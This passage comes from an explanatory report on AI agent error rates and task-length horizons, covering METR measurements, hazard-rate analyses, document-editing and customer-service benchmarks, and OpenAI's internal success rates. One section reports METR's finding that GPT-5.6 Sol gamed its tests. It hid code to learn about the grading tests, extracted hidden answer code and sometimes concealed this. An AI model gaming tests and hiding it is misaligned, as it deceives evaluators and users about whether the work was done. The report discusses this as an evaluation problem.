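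Even the slope β is less reliable than it looks, because it depends heavily on a few failures at very easy tasks. The logistic curve predicts near-certain success on short tasks, but models occasionally fail them, and the curve has to flatten to fit those failures. METR tested the effect by recalculating the horizons as if Claude Opus 4.6 had passed every run on tasks shorter than 15 minutes. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than 2 hours, but the 50% horizon, which is the headline figure, fell from 12 hours to 9 even though the results were strictly better. METR calculates the 80% horizon from the same two fitted numbers as the 50% horizon, so it is not an independent check.

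### Whether the hazard falls during a task

An agent can complete much longer tasks if it repairs its mistakes. If it errs on 1% of steps but fixes nine errors out of ten, only 0.1% of steps leave an unfixed error, and its 50% horizon (the task length at which it succeeds half the time) rises from 69 steps to 693.

METR's human testers succeeded on about 50% of tasks lasting an hour and a half. If their hazard rate had been constant, their success rate would have fallen to about 6% at 12 hours, but it was still above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better than AI models at correcting failed subtasks. He also suggested that the testers might have differed in skill, with only the better ones still succeeding on the long tasks.

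In February 2026 Ord gave up the assumption of a constant hazard rate for AI agents as well. Another analyst had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, success(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^k), where λ sets the scale and k determines how the hazard changes over the task. The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. Ord reports in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that k was below 1 for every model, typically around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people.

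For a given 50% horizon, a lower k means more success on very long tasks but less on short ones, so the 99% horizon is shorter. Ord notes that the Weibull curve puts the 99% horizon at a twentieth of what the logistic curve gives, and that the data don't show which to prefer. A Weibull curve drawn through the 50% and 80% horizons in the worked case would have a k of about 0.69 and a 99% horizon of about 2 minutes. The gap between the curves is smaller there because they agree at 80% as well as at 50%, which separately fitted curves need not do. When METR used both types of curve to predict results on groups of tasks left out of the fit, the two did about equally well.

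But a k below 1 can come from pooling easy and hard tasks, even if no single task gets safer as the agent works through it. Suppose half the tasks in a benchmark have a half-life of one hour and the other half have a half-life of ten hours, with a constant hazard in every task. The pooled success rate is 72% for one-hour tasks, 37% for five-hour tasks and 34% for six-hour tasks. Read as a single survival curve, those figures imply a 28% chance of failure in the first hour and less than 9% in the sixth. The hazard appears to fall only because nearly all the successes at five hours are on tasks with the ten-hour half-life. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper.

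Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that if the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, falling, constant and rising hazards can all produce exactly the same logistic curve, given the right mix of easy and hard tasks. The worked case is in that range, with a ratio of 0.194. More data of the same kind wouldn't show whether its hazard is falling, constant or rising.

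Repeated runs can help show whether the hazard changes during a task. If it is constant, the chance that two runs of a one-hour task both succeed should equal the chance that one run of a two-hour task of the same kind succeeds. If the hazard falls, the second hour of the long task is less risky than the first, so two successes in a row on the short task will be less common than one success on the long task. If the hazard rises, they will be more common.

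Zhao applied this test to METR's published runs and found no clear evidence of a falling hazard in any model. For all five leading models in METR's older data, the results pointed to a rising hazard. The newer data are less clear. Three of the five leading models that Zhao could test most carefully showed the same pattern, but the pattern disappeared in all ten models when he used only tasks whose length METR had measured by timing people.

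A "rising hazard" might also mean only that longer tasks are harder for agents than the time humans spend on them suggests. The test also assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, which can't be confirmed from the data. Zhao, the paper's only author, discloses that AI assistants did much of the mathematical derivation and wrote the code, though he checked the results himself. The analysis undermines the claim that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on, but it doesn't establish that they become more likely to fail.

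The evidence that tasks differ in difficulty is much clearer. Zhao cites a finding that a model had the same result in every run of a METR task in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if each run had an independent chance of success. He also cites an estimate that tasks must be about 2.3 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon for four runs to all succeed half the time. If the hazard were constant within each task, they would have to be four times shorter. METR's agents are therefore more like Agent A, which always fails the same tasks, than their success rates alone would suggest.

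### Long execution with the plan supplied

A more direct way to study the hazard is to make one task longer. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave a model a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of common five-letter words. On every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The model needed no outside knowledge and didn't have to make a plan, so any failure would come from a mistake in carrying out these steps.

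In the main experiment, the models answered without reasoning first. All but the smallest got the first turn right almost every time. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than an even chance of being error-free after 15 turns. With a steady 99% accuracy per turn, its chance would not have fallen below even until turn 69. Larger models from the same family stayed accurate for many more turns than smaller ones, although most were equally good at the first turn.

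Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversation went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the model's previous answers in the conversation history to contain a chosen share of errors. Even with an error-free history, the models of up to 32 billion parameters were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so the length of the conversation explained some of the decline. Accuracy fell further as the researchers inserted more errors, an effect they call self-conditioning. A language model learns to continue text in the most likely way, and after a string of wrong totals, the most likely continuation may be another wrong total.

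Increasing model size solved only part of the problem. Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were nearly perfect at turn 100 when their history contained no errors, but they too got worse when it did.

Self-conditioning can't reduce the chance of a flawless run, because it starts only after the first error. It therefore doesn't change the hazard rate in tasks where a single error means failure. It does harm in tasks where mistakes can be repaired or a partly correct result is useful, because it makes the agent less reliable when it needs to recover.

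Reasoning models were mostly unaffected by errors earlier in the conversation. With reasoning switched on, the Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 when all the previous answers were wrong as when they were all correct. Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible causes. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to solve the problem instead of continuing the pattern, and the models may treat each turn independently because their earlier reasoning has been removed from the conversation. In the reasoning the researchers inspected, the models didn't refer back to their earlier answers.

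Other remedies worked less well. The Gemma models improved at first when told to recheck their previous total at every turn, but then ran out of room for text. The Qwen reasoning models, given the same instruction, often made new mistakes while checking. Taking a majority vote over several attempts helped only slightly. Deleting all but the most recent turns worked well, but only because this task needs nothing except the latest total.

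Reasoning also greatly increased how much a model could do in a single turn. Sinha and colleagues looked for the longest list of words that each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without reasoning, no model they tested got beyond six words. With reasoning, the limit was 120 words for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 2,176 for GPT-5.

Adding up numbers is very different from office work, and these models date from 2025. Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in realistic tasks by reading annotated records of failed runs. They judged that something similar had happened in about 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on a simulated shopping site and 48% on a test of household tasks. These are rough estimates, because an agent that repeats a failed action may simply not know what else to do.

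### Delegated document editing

Microsoft researchers Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) ran a more realistic test in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*. They gave models real documents from 52 fields, including accounting ledgers, recipes, subtitles, crystallography files and Python code. Their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, has 310 sets of documents, each with five to ten editing tasks.

Every edit is reversible, so the researchers could compare the result with the original document instead of writing reference answers. For example, a model might split a ledger into a separate file for each category of expense, then merge the files back into one in date order. If it made no mistakes, the merged file would match the original. A relay consists of ten such round trips, or 20 edits, and nobody checks the work between them. Each edit takes place in a new session where the model can't see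 its earlier conversation, so any damage carries over only in the document itself.

A separate program for each field compares the final document with the original. In a recipe, the program deducts many points if 200 g of butter becomes 800 g, but none if it becomes 0.2 kg. The documents are short, at 2,000 to 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), but the model also receives 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related material that it doesn't need.

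All 19 models damaged the documents. After 20 edits, the average loss was 50%, and the loss was about 25% for the best three models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. These losses are drops in a similarity score, so a 25% loss does not mean that a quarter of the words were wrong. The table shows the scores of six models, out of 100.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits | After 20 edits, with tools |
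|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | not tested |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 68.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7 | 74.4 | 66.1 | 63.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 90.8 | 69.9 | 60.5 | 52.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 88.9 | 62.2 | 49.5 | 40.4 |

All four models that Laban and colleagues tested with tools lost more than they did without them, by an average of 6 points. In the main test, a model had to write out the whole edited document, while the tools let it run code or change a single line. The tools made the models read two to five times as much text, and the models still rewrote files by hand more often than they edited them with code. GPT-5.4, which used code the most, lost only 3 points more. The researchers used a basic harness, so a better one might well reverse this result.

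The damage was also uneven. Many round trips did almost no harm, and about 80% of the total loss came from critical failures, which Laban and colleagues defined as single round trips that lowered the score by at least 10 points. The stronger models did better mainly because they had critical failures later and less often. Still, 38% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's relays and 55% of GPT-5.4's had at least one. Weaker models tended to delete content, while the leading ones tended to keep it but introduce errors, which are harder for a reader to notice.

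A constant error rate would have led to even greater losses. GPT-5.4 kept 94.3% after one round trip. At that rate it would have kept 56% after ten (0.943¹⁰), but it kept 71.5%. Its critical failures also became rarer, occurring in 13.9% of relays on the first round trip but in less than 5% of the surviving relays on each of the last three. The harder documents probably failed early and left the easier ones, as in a benchmark that mixes easy and hard tasks. Difficulty varied by field, for instance. Seventeen of the 19 models preserved Python files almost perfectly, while Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 98% in only 11 of the 52 fields. Edits also repeat within a relay, so a document that has survived each of them once will probably survive them again. The model could not have learned from experience, because every session was new.

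Scores on short tests were a poor guide to scores on long ones. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after two edits (91.5 and 91.1) but finished at 48.3 and 64.1. Document length also had a larger effect as the edits accumulated. An extra 1,000 tokens lowered GPT-5.4's score by about 0.7 points after two edits and 3.6 points after 20. In a test of 100 edits, its score fell below 60, though the losses slowed down.

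The study gives good reason to be cautious about unsupervised editing, but it tested models released up to March 2026, and scores were rising quickly. GPT-4o, the oldest OpenAI model in the test, ended with a score of 14.7, while GPT-5.4, released 16 months later, ended with 71.5.

### What a small gain per step is worth

When errors are rare, halving them roughly doubles the length of task an agent can complete. Raising q from 99% to 99.5% lengthens the 50% horizon from 69 steps to 138. The same half-point gain from 80% adds less than a tenth of a step to a horizon of about three.

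Sinha and colleagues conclude that tests of short tasks can make progress appear to slow down when it hasn't. In their results, Gemini 2.5 Pro's 120 additions imply an accuracy of about 99.8% per addition, and GPT-5's 2,176 imply about 99.99%, if the error rate was constant. GPT-5 can therefore do a job 18 times as long, but a test that asked for one addition at a time would need thousands of questions to tell the two models apart.

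How much a firm benefits from a more reliable agent depends on how long its tasks are. If the agent's success rate per step rises from 99% to 99.5%, its success rate on a five-step task rises from 95% to 98%, and on a 100-step task from 37% to 61%. On a 1,000-step task, the agent still fails more than 99% of the time, so the firm would notice no difference.

A small gain also does little if the failures come from a few hard steps. Suppose a task has 99 routine steps, each with a 99.9% chance of success, and one hard step with a 50% chance. The agent completes the task 45% of the time. Halving the errors on all routine steps raises that to only 48%, whereas raising the hard step's chance of success to 75% raises the completion rate to 68%. Splitting the work into small steps and voting among several attempts at each would have the same limitation, because a vote can remove occasional slips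 but not an error that most attempts share. The document study and METR's repeated runs both suggest that failures cluster like this, so a firm should find out where its agent fails before it pays for a slightly better average.

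## Error rates of agents, in tests and at work

The best agent METR had tested by May 2026 had an 80% horizon of about three hours, which means it should complete about 80% of software tasks that take a skilled person that long. OpenAI estimates that agents completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks its staff gave them in October 2026. Both results are much better than earlier ones. The two figures differ partly because METR and OpenAI count hours and successes differently, and partly because real work is harder than the tests.

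### METR's 80% horizons

METR's headline figure is the 50% horizon, but an employer would care more about the 80% horizon, which is far shorter.

| Model | Set of tasks | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | old | 2 h 17 min | 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | old | 4 h 49 min | 27 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), first estimate | new | 14 h 30 min | 1 h 3 min |
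| Claude Opus 4.6, corrected in March | new | about 12 h | just over 1 h |
| Claude Mythos Preview (May 2026) | new | at least 16 h | about 3 h |

METR made all of these measurements. The GPT-5 figures are from a forum post by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, and the Claude Opus 4.5 figures are from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons widened during 2025. OpenAI's o3, released in April, had a 50% horizon of 1 hour 32 minutes and an 80% horizon of 20 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon was three times as long, but its 80% horizon was only seven minutes longer. The Decoder took this to mean that the newer model was better mainly at long tasks. A few odd failures on very easy tasks may also have contributed, because they distort METR's fitted curve.

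The 80% horizon then grew from 27 minutes to about three hours in half a year, but METR changed its tasks in between. In January 2026 it added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, often because a description was confusing or the scoring had errors. The total rose from 170 to 228, and the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and relied on estimates for the others.

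GPT-5's 50% horizon rose by 55% on the new tasks, to 3 hours 34 minutes, although the model was the same. Claude Opus 4.5's rose by 11%, while the horizons of two early GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%. Because older models scored lower and newer ones higher, progress since 2023 looked faster, with the 50% horizon doubling every 131 days instead of every 165. METR says the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

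The change log on METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* records that METR also corrected a mistake in its regularisation in March. Regularisation is a mathematical penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking an extreme shape. The correction reduced Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by about two and a half hours but hardly changed its 80% horizon.

These revisions explain many of the conflicting published numbers. GPT-5's 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes on the old tasks and 3 hours 34 minutes on the new ones before the correction. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, rounds the later value to 3 hours. The published 80% figures also need care. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes on the old tasks. If it rose by the same 55% as the 50% horizon, it would be about 39 minutes on the new tasks, and Mythos Preview's would be nearly five times as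 long. Comparing Mythos Preview's directly with the old 25 minutes gives more than seven times.

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam gives Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of four hours, while METR's figure is about three. The difference is small both on METR's logarithmic chart and compared with the uncertainty. Only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, so a few lucky or unlucky runs can move the top of the curve. Lee reports that METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy".

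The same multiple of the horizon can also represent different amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 models without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human working time. He found that difficulty hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, then climbs almost in a straight line. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Nearly all of the growth from GPT-5's 25 minutes to Mythos Preview's three hours is in the steep range, so it represents more improvement than the same multiple would among shorter tasks.

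A horizon also doesn't give the chance of success on any particular task. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks lasting 90 minutes to three hours, around its 50% horizon. The agent always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the scoring of cheating

An agent can also pass a test without doing the work. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in its standard harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one case, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests that would grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

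METR normally counts such runs as failures, which gives Sol a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours (95% interval: 5 to 40 hours). Discarding the runs gives 71 hours (13 to 11,400), and counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. METR considers none of these a robust measurement, and it thinks Sol was not far ahead of other leading models of the time.

The choice of how to count cheating matters so much because very few tasks determine the upper end of the curve. Suppose an agent makes ten runs at 16-hour tasks, of which four succeed honestly, three fail and three involve cheating. Its success rate is 40% if the cheating counts as failure, 57% if the tester discards it and 70% if it counts as success. If a logistic curve with the slope from the previous section's worked case (0.85) passes through that one point, the 50% horizon is about 10, 22 or 43 hours, a fourfold range that depends only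 on how three runs are counted. In the real test, discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, so little data constrained the upper end of the curve.

For someone deciding whether to rely on the agent, 11.3 hours is the most useful of the three numbers, because a programmer who asks for working code doesn't want code that tricks the tests. Such a failure is also worse than an ordinary one because it looks like a success, and METR noted that Sol sometimes concealed its misbehaviour. But 11.3 hours may understate Sol's capability, since Sol might have solved some of the same tasks honestly without the loophole.

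METR believes that a model's cheating rate also depends on the harness's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks, so an employer could see more or less cheating than METR did. OpenAI had a right to review METR's account before publication, and METR says it made no changes to its conclusions or tone as a result.

### METR's November 2026 update

METR published a broader set of tests on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) evaluates publicly available models on work that could speed up AI research and development. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article, reports that the new tests include tasks that would take people far longer than those in the earlier set, and others that are more open-ended.

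Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but the models were weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. In one task, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful. How bad this result is depends on how often the same researchers would approve a colleague's design, but it is far below the 80% success rates on coding. In another task, the models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

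One likely cause is how developers train these models. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for successful attempts, which is easy to do when a program can run the code or check the mathematical answer, but much harder when success is ill-defined or takes months to confirm, as with the choice of a research direction. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on the reliability study described earlier, welcomed the more open-ended tests and said the models' shortcomings on them did not surprise him.

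The update greatly limits what anyone can infer from a three-hour horizon. METR's older tasks all have clear success criteria that software can check. Much office work has no such check, and an agent that can write a program that would take a person three hours may be unable to produce a research plan that an expert would accept.

### Repeated customer-service tasks

Tests such as τ-bench repeat the same job, so they show errors in routine work more directly. The newer scores come from the 26 sound airline tasks, so they can't be compared directly with GPT-4o's retail scores from 2024, but they show how error rates have changed from model to model.

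The failure rate halved in the 21 months between Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-5.2, then roughly halved again in the four months before GPT-5.5, which failed in 20.5% of runs. Claude 3 Haiku succeeded in all three runs on at most 12% of the tasks, GPT-5.2 on about half, and GPT-5.5 on at least 69%. The estimate of half for GPT-5.2 is calculated from the published accuracy and consistency scores, and could easily be off by one or two of the 26 tasks.

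Outside researchers produced those scores, whereas OpenAI itself produced the "4/4 reliability" results for o1 pro mode. The leading models in 2026 did worse on E-Bench, which uses more varied software. Even the best model tested failed in about a quarter of runs.

Customer-service agents have become much more dependable, but one failed run in five is still far too many for an unsupervised refund desk. At that rate, a desk handling 200 requests a day would get about 40 wrong. The tests are also weak evidence of how agents would do on longer jobs for which nobody has written down the correct result.

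### Success rates inside OpenAI

OpenAI first published data on such jobs in September 2026, in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*. A second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, followed on 18 November. Both describe how the company's researchers use coding agents, which write and run programs, to help develop new AI models.

These are observations of ordinary work, so the results describe whatever tasks the researchers chose to delegate that month, rather than a fixed list as in a benchmark. OpenAI estimates how long each task would have taken a person and whether the agent completed it without human intervention. An agent that needed one correction before producing a good result would count as unsuccessful, even if its user was satisfied.

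| Estimated human working time | Success, March 2026 | Success, October 2026 | Change in failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | 77% to 54% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | 87% to 65% |

OpenAI reports that agents now complete nearly half of the two-to-four-hour tasks on their own. The success rate on these tasks doubled in seven months, but the failure rate fell by less than a third. On the longer tasks, the success rate nearly tripled, while the failure rate fell by a quarter. A researcher who gets usable work twice as often will notice a great improvement, but most attempts still fail, so the work still has to be checked.

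Success also depends heavily on the kind of task. OpenAI's agents completed 79% of assignments to monitor a training run (the long computation in which a model learns), 35% of assignments to launch one, and 25% of assignments to write inference code, which runs a finished model for its users. They also handled 72% of technical questions and 29% of requests to build environments for training and testing models, as reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

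TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates for broader categories between August and October: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. Watching a training run and reporting a problem leaves little room for an unnoticed error to spread, while inference code has to work with a large existing system. That may explain part of the difference, but the tasks probably also differ in length, and comparing them by type alone doesn't separate the two effects.

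### Changes in what researchers delegate

OpenAI warned that part of the improvement may come from changes in what its researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). A change in the mix of tasks can have a large effect on the average success rate. Suppose a team gives its agents only two kinds of work, and their success rates stay at 79% for monitoring and 25% for inference code. If monitoring grows from a fifth of the tasks to half, the average rises from 36% to 52%, although the agents are no better at either kind of work.

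The bias can also go the other way. People tend to give harder work to an assistant that has done well, which lowers its success rate even as it improves. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers gave their agents longer and more complex tasks between January and August. Separating OpenAI's results by length of task removes some of this effect, since replacing one-hour jobs with five-hour jobs can't by itself lower the success rate for two-to-four-hour jobs. That rate can still fall if researchers choose harder jobs of the same length.

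Nobody can tell from the published rates which bias is larger. To find out, OpenAI would have to rerun a sample of March's tasks with October's agents, or compare the two months within narrow types of work. Better models probably account for much of the gains, because the gains are large and agree fairly well with the trend in benchmarks.

Researchers have also changed how they work. In October the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at OpenAI's customer prices, 62% more than in September. By mid-October more than two thirds were running at least four agents at once. Someone supervising four agents probably writes shorter instructions than someone supervising one, and may be more willing to abandon a run that goes wrong. Both habits would lower the measured success rate without making the agents less useful.

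### OpenAI's results as time horizons

OpenAI's two length bands allow a rough comparison with METR's results. On a logarithmic scale, the bands' midpoints are about 2 hours 50 minutes and 5 hours 40 minutes. A logistic curve through the two March success rates gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes, and one through the October rates gives about 2 hours 15 minutes. So the workplace 50% horizon grew by a factor of about 2.6 in seven months, or doubled roughly every five months. On METR's new tasks, the 50% horizon has doubled about every 131 days (a little over four months) since 2023, so the pace at work was not very different.

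The same curves give 80% horizons of about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October, a much smaller gain. These shorter horizons are far less certain because they lie well outside the range of the data. Rounding differences in OpenAI's percentages could change either horizon by several minutes, enough to erase the gain or double it.

Success rates fell less steeply with task length in October than in March. In March, agents did nearly twice as well on the shorter band as on the longer one, but in October they did only about 1.3 times as well. Agents may have become less prone to errors that build up over a long job. Many of the remaining failures may also have causes unrelated to length, such as an unclear request, which now limit success on short tasks too.

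### Naam's comparison

Naam argues that benchmarks greatly overstate what agents can do at work. He estimates that agents at OpenAI succeed at 80% of tasks that take a person about 16 minutes. His estimate for Google is about nine minutes, based on a chart that Google DeepMind published when it released Gemini 4 Argon. That chart resembles OpenAI's but covers only one period, so it shows no trend.

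Naam compares these with much longer benchmark horizons. His ratios, 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google, imply benchmark horizons of about nine hours and six hours at 80% success. He derived these horizons, which METR did not measure, from the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmark results into one score. Among the models METR had tested, the 80% horizon doubled with each gain of about five points on the index.

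That extrapolation is reasonable. Going from Mythos Preview's three hours to nine would take about one and a half doublings, or seven to eight index points. At Epoch's recent estimate of 14 points a year, that is roughly half a year of progress. But METR's older tasks could hardly confirm the extrapolation, because an agent with an 80% horizon of nine hours would probably have a 50% horizon of more than 40 hours. The gap from the three hours METR measured is about twelvefold for OpenAI and twentyfold for Google, and the models both companies were using by the autumn were probably better than Mythos Preview.

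Much of the gap may arise because METR mostly timed skilled contractors who had never seen the task before. METR compares them to new employees or freelancers and says its times probably overstate how long an expert would need. Someone who wrote a program last month can fix it far faster than a newcomer who must first work out what it does. Naam accepts this and cites an estimate that the difference could be as much as tenfold.

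If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the project, a 16-minute job there could take one of METR's contractors up to ten times as long, or 2 hours 40 minutes, which is close to Mythos Preview's measured horizon. Google's nine minutes would become up to an hour and a half. The extrapolated benchmark horizons would still be three to four times as long as these adjusted figures. Ten times is the top of the range, however, and the gap would be larger if experts and newcomers differed by less.

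Unclear or impossible requests account for another part. Naam raised his OpenAI figure to allow for such requests and for faults in the agents' tools. He says different allowances would not change his overall conclusions much. He doesn't describe the Google figure as adjusted, so some of the difference between nine and 16 minutes may come from his correction.

An 80% horizon is very sensitive to such faults. Suppose 15% of requests are impossible, whatever their length. To reach 80% overall, an agent must complete 94% of the others, which it can do only on much shorter tasks. On a logistic curve with a slope of 0.85, the impossible requests reduce the 80% horizon by four fifths but the 50% horizon by only a third. When the workplace success rate is this close to its 85% ceiling, a small error in the estimated share of impossible requests can change the estimated horizon severalfold.

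The same sensitivity weakens Naam's claim about growth. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implies, and concludes that the gap between tests and work is widening. He may be right about the 80% horizon, since the rough estimate above also shows it growing little. But success on tasks of two to eight hours improved quickly over the slightly longer period from March. Employers who need short jobs done reliably have gained less than those who can use an agent that completes long jobs about half the time.

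Changes in what researchers delegate could also affect Naam's comparison. If researchers use scripts for the easy jobs, or hand over a nine-minute problem only after failing to solve it themselves, the short tasks agents get at work will be harder than their estimated times suggest, which could make the 80% horizon look too short. But if researchers avoid giving agents jobs they expect the agents to fail, the horizon would look too long. Naam makes a strong case that a benchmark horizon can't be read as a workplace horizon. His ratios of 33 and 41 are much less certain, because each depends on an extrapolated benchmark score and an estimate of how long a person would have taken.

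### Where the remaining errors come from

Benchmark tasks leave out many of the difficulties of a job. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists several that METR itself acknowledges. A program scores every task, so the benchmark excludes work whose quality is a matter of judgement. No task requires the agent to coordinate or compete with other agents. Few tasks require it to conserve a limited resource, and few penalise a single mistake. These omissions explain why agents with long horizons still fail at short jobs. But Witkin goes too far in concluding that these and other flaws leave the benchmark with almost no value as a guide to AI progress, since OpenAI's workplace data showed large gains over the same period.

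The most important difference between tests and work may be that work lacks an automatic check. When METR judged agents' work as a whole instead of by automatic tests, performance dropped substantially. A program can pass every test and still be badly documented or break something the tests don't cover. The person who has to maintain that program would reject it, even though a benchmark would accept it.

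OpenAI's researchers describe similar problems. TechRadar reports that agents still struggle with planning experiments and with the quality of their software, and that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. Infobae reports that some researchers told OpenAI the agents lack "research taste" and that their output needs close review before anyone runs it at a larger scale. If OpenAI's estimates of success miss some hidden mistakes, the true error rate is higher than the published one.

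Requests at work are also less complete than test instructions. METR gives its agents self-contained instructions with a clear goal. A colleague might ask for "the same plot as last week, but with the new data", and the agent has to find out which plot and which data. Lee points out that goals can also change during a project, and that people may disagree afterwards about whether the result was good. Employers could prevent some of these failures by giving better instructions, without changing the model.

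OpenAI's researchers value the agents despite their high error rates. In an internal survey, 27 of 28 said they would rather work with the company's latest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. An agent that fails more than half of its longer tasks can still help them a lot because they choose its tasks, watch several attempts at once and discard the bad ones. A firm that let the same agents work unsupervised would have the same error rate without those protections.

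## Error rates of reasoning models on single questions

When asked single questions with checkable answers, the best reasoning models now make almost no mistakes in school mathematics, but they still state false facts and answer questions that have no answer. Single questions require no tools or long series of actions, so when a model is marked wrong, either the model made a mistake or the question is flawed.

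### Cleaning up easy benchmarks

Developers tend to retire a benchmark once models score around 95% on it, because they assume the remaining errors are mostly faults in the test. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues checked this assumption on 15 old, easy benchmarks in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025). They gave the questions to several leading models and inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong answer keys and threw out questions that were contradictory, ambiguous or incomplete. In one discarded question, a farmer has ten stalls of cows at the start and twenty in the second sentence.

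Faulty questions caused about half of the apparent errors on GSM8K, a well-known set of grade-school word problems. When Vendrow and colleagues discarded 26 of the 300 questions they sampled, the average number of errors per model fell from 10.1 to 5.2. Faulty questions caused 77% of the apparent errors on SVAMP, a simpler set, but only 10% on the Winograd set, which asks what a pronoun refers to. One Winograd question describes someone who stirred coffee with a pen, which was a bad idea "because it got full of ink". Most of the models, including OpenAI's o3-mini, failed to identify "it" as the coffee.

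Vendrow and colleagues acknowledge that the cleaning would miss a wrong answer key if every model agreed with it, because nobody inspected such questions. Some of the cleaned sets also have as few as 100 questions, too few to tell a perfect model from one that errs 1% of the time.

### Which errors reasoning removed

The cleaned sets allow a fairly direct comparison of models with and without training for reasoning. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on the same base model as V3, and o1 was OpenAI's reasoning counterpart to GPT-4o. The table shows the total number of errors Vendrow and colleagues counted for each model.

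| Cleaned questions | GPT-4o (Nov. 2024) | o1 (high effort) | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (1,236) | 33 | 3 | 19 | 5 |
| Logic (591) | 8 | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| Tables (173) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Reading comprehension (557) | 12 | 5 | 13 | 13 |
| Pronouns (195) | 12 | 5 | 16 | 7 |

Both reasoning models made far fewer errors in mathematics and logic, where a model can write out the steps and catch mistakes. They improved less on pronouns, and R1 was no better than V3 at reading comprehension. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which wasn't a reasoning model, made only three pronoun errors, the fewest of any model. Reasoning also did not make up for the other weaknesses of a small model, o3-mini, which made 35 errors at high effort on one set of 164 reading questions, more than any other model in the study.

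These counts stop at models from January 2025. Google DeepMind studied a similar question in newer models with Humanity's First Exam, a test of easy arithmetic, reading and logic released on 24 November 2026. According to Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, the test groups its questions into families and repeats them. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, was right every time on 92.4% of the easy families. When one success was enough, the top twelve models scored between 99.3% and 100%.

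A model that scores 92.4% can get far fewer than 7.6% of easy questions wrong. If errors were equally likely in every family and the attempts were independent, the score would imply an error rate of about 0.8% per answer with ten attempts per family, and about 0.08% with a hundred. The errors probably cluster in a few families, in which case the error rate is even lower on most easy questions and much higher on some.

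### Accuracy, wrong answers and declined answers

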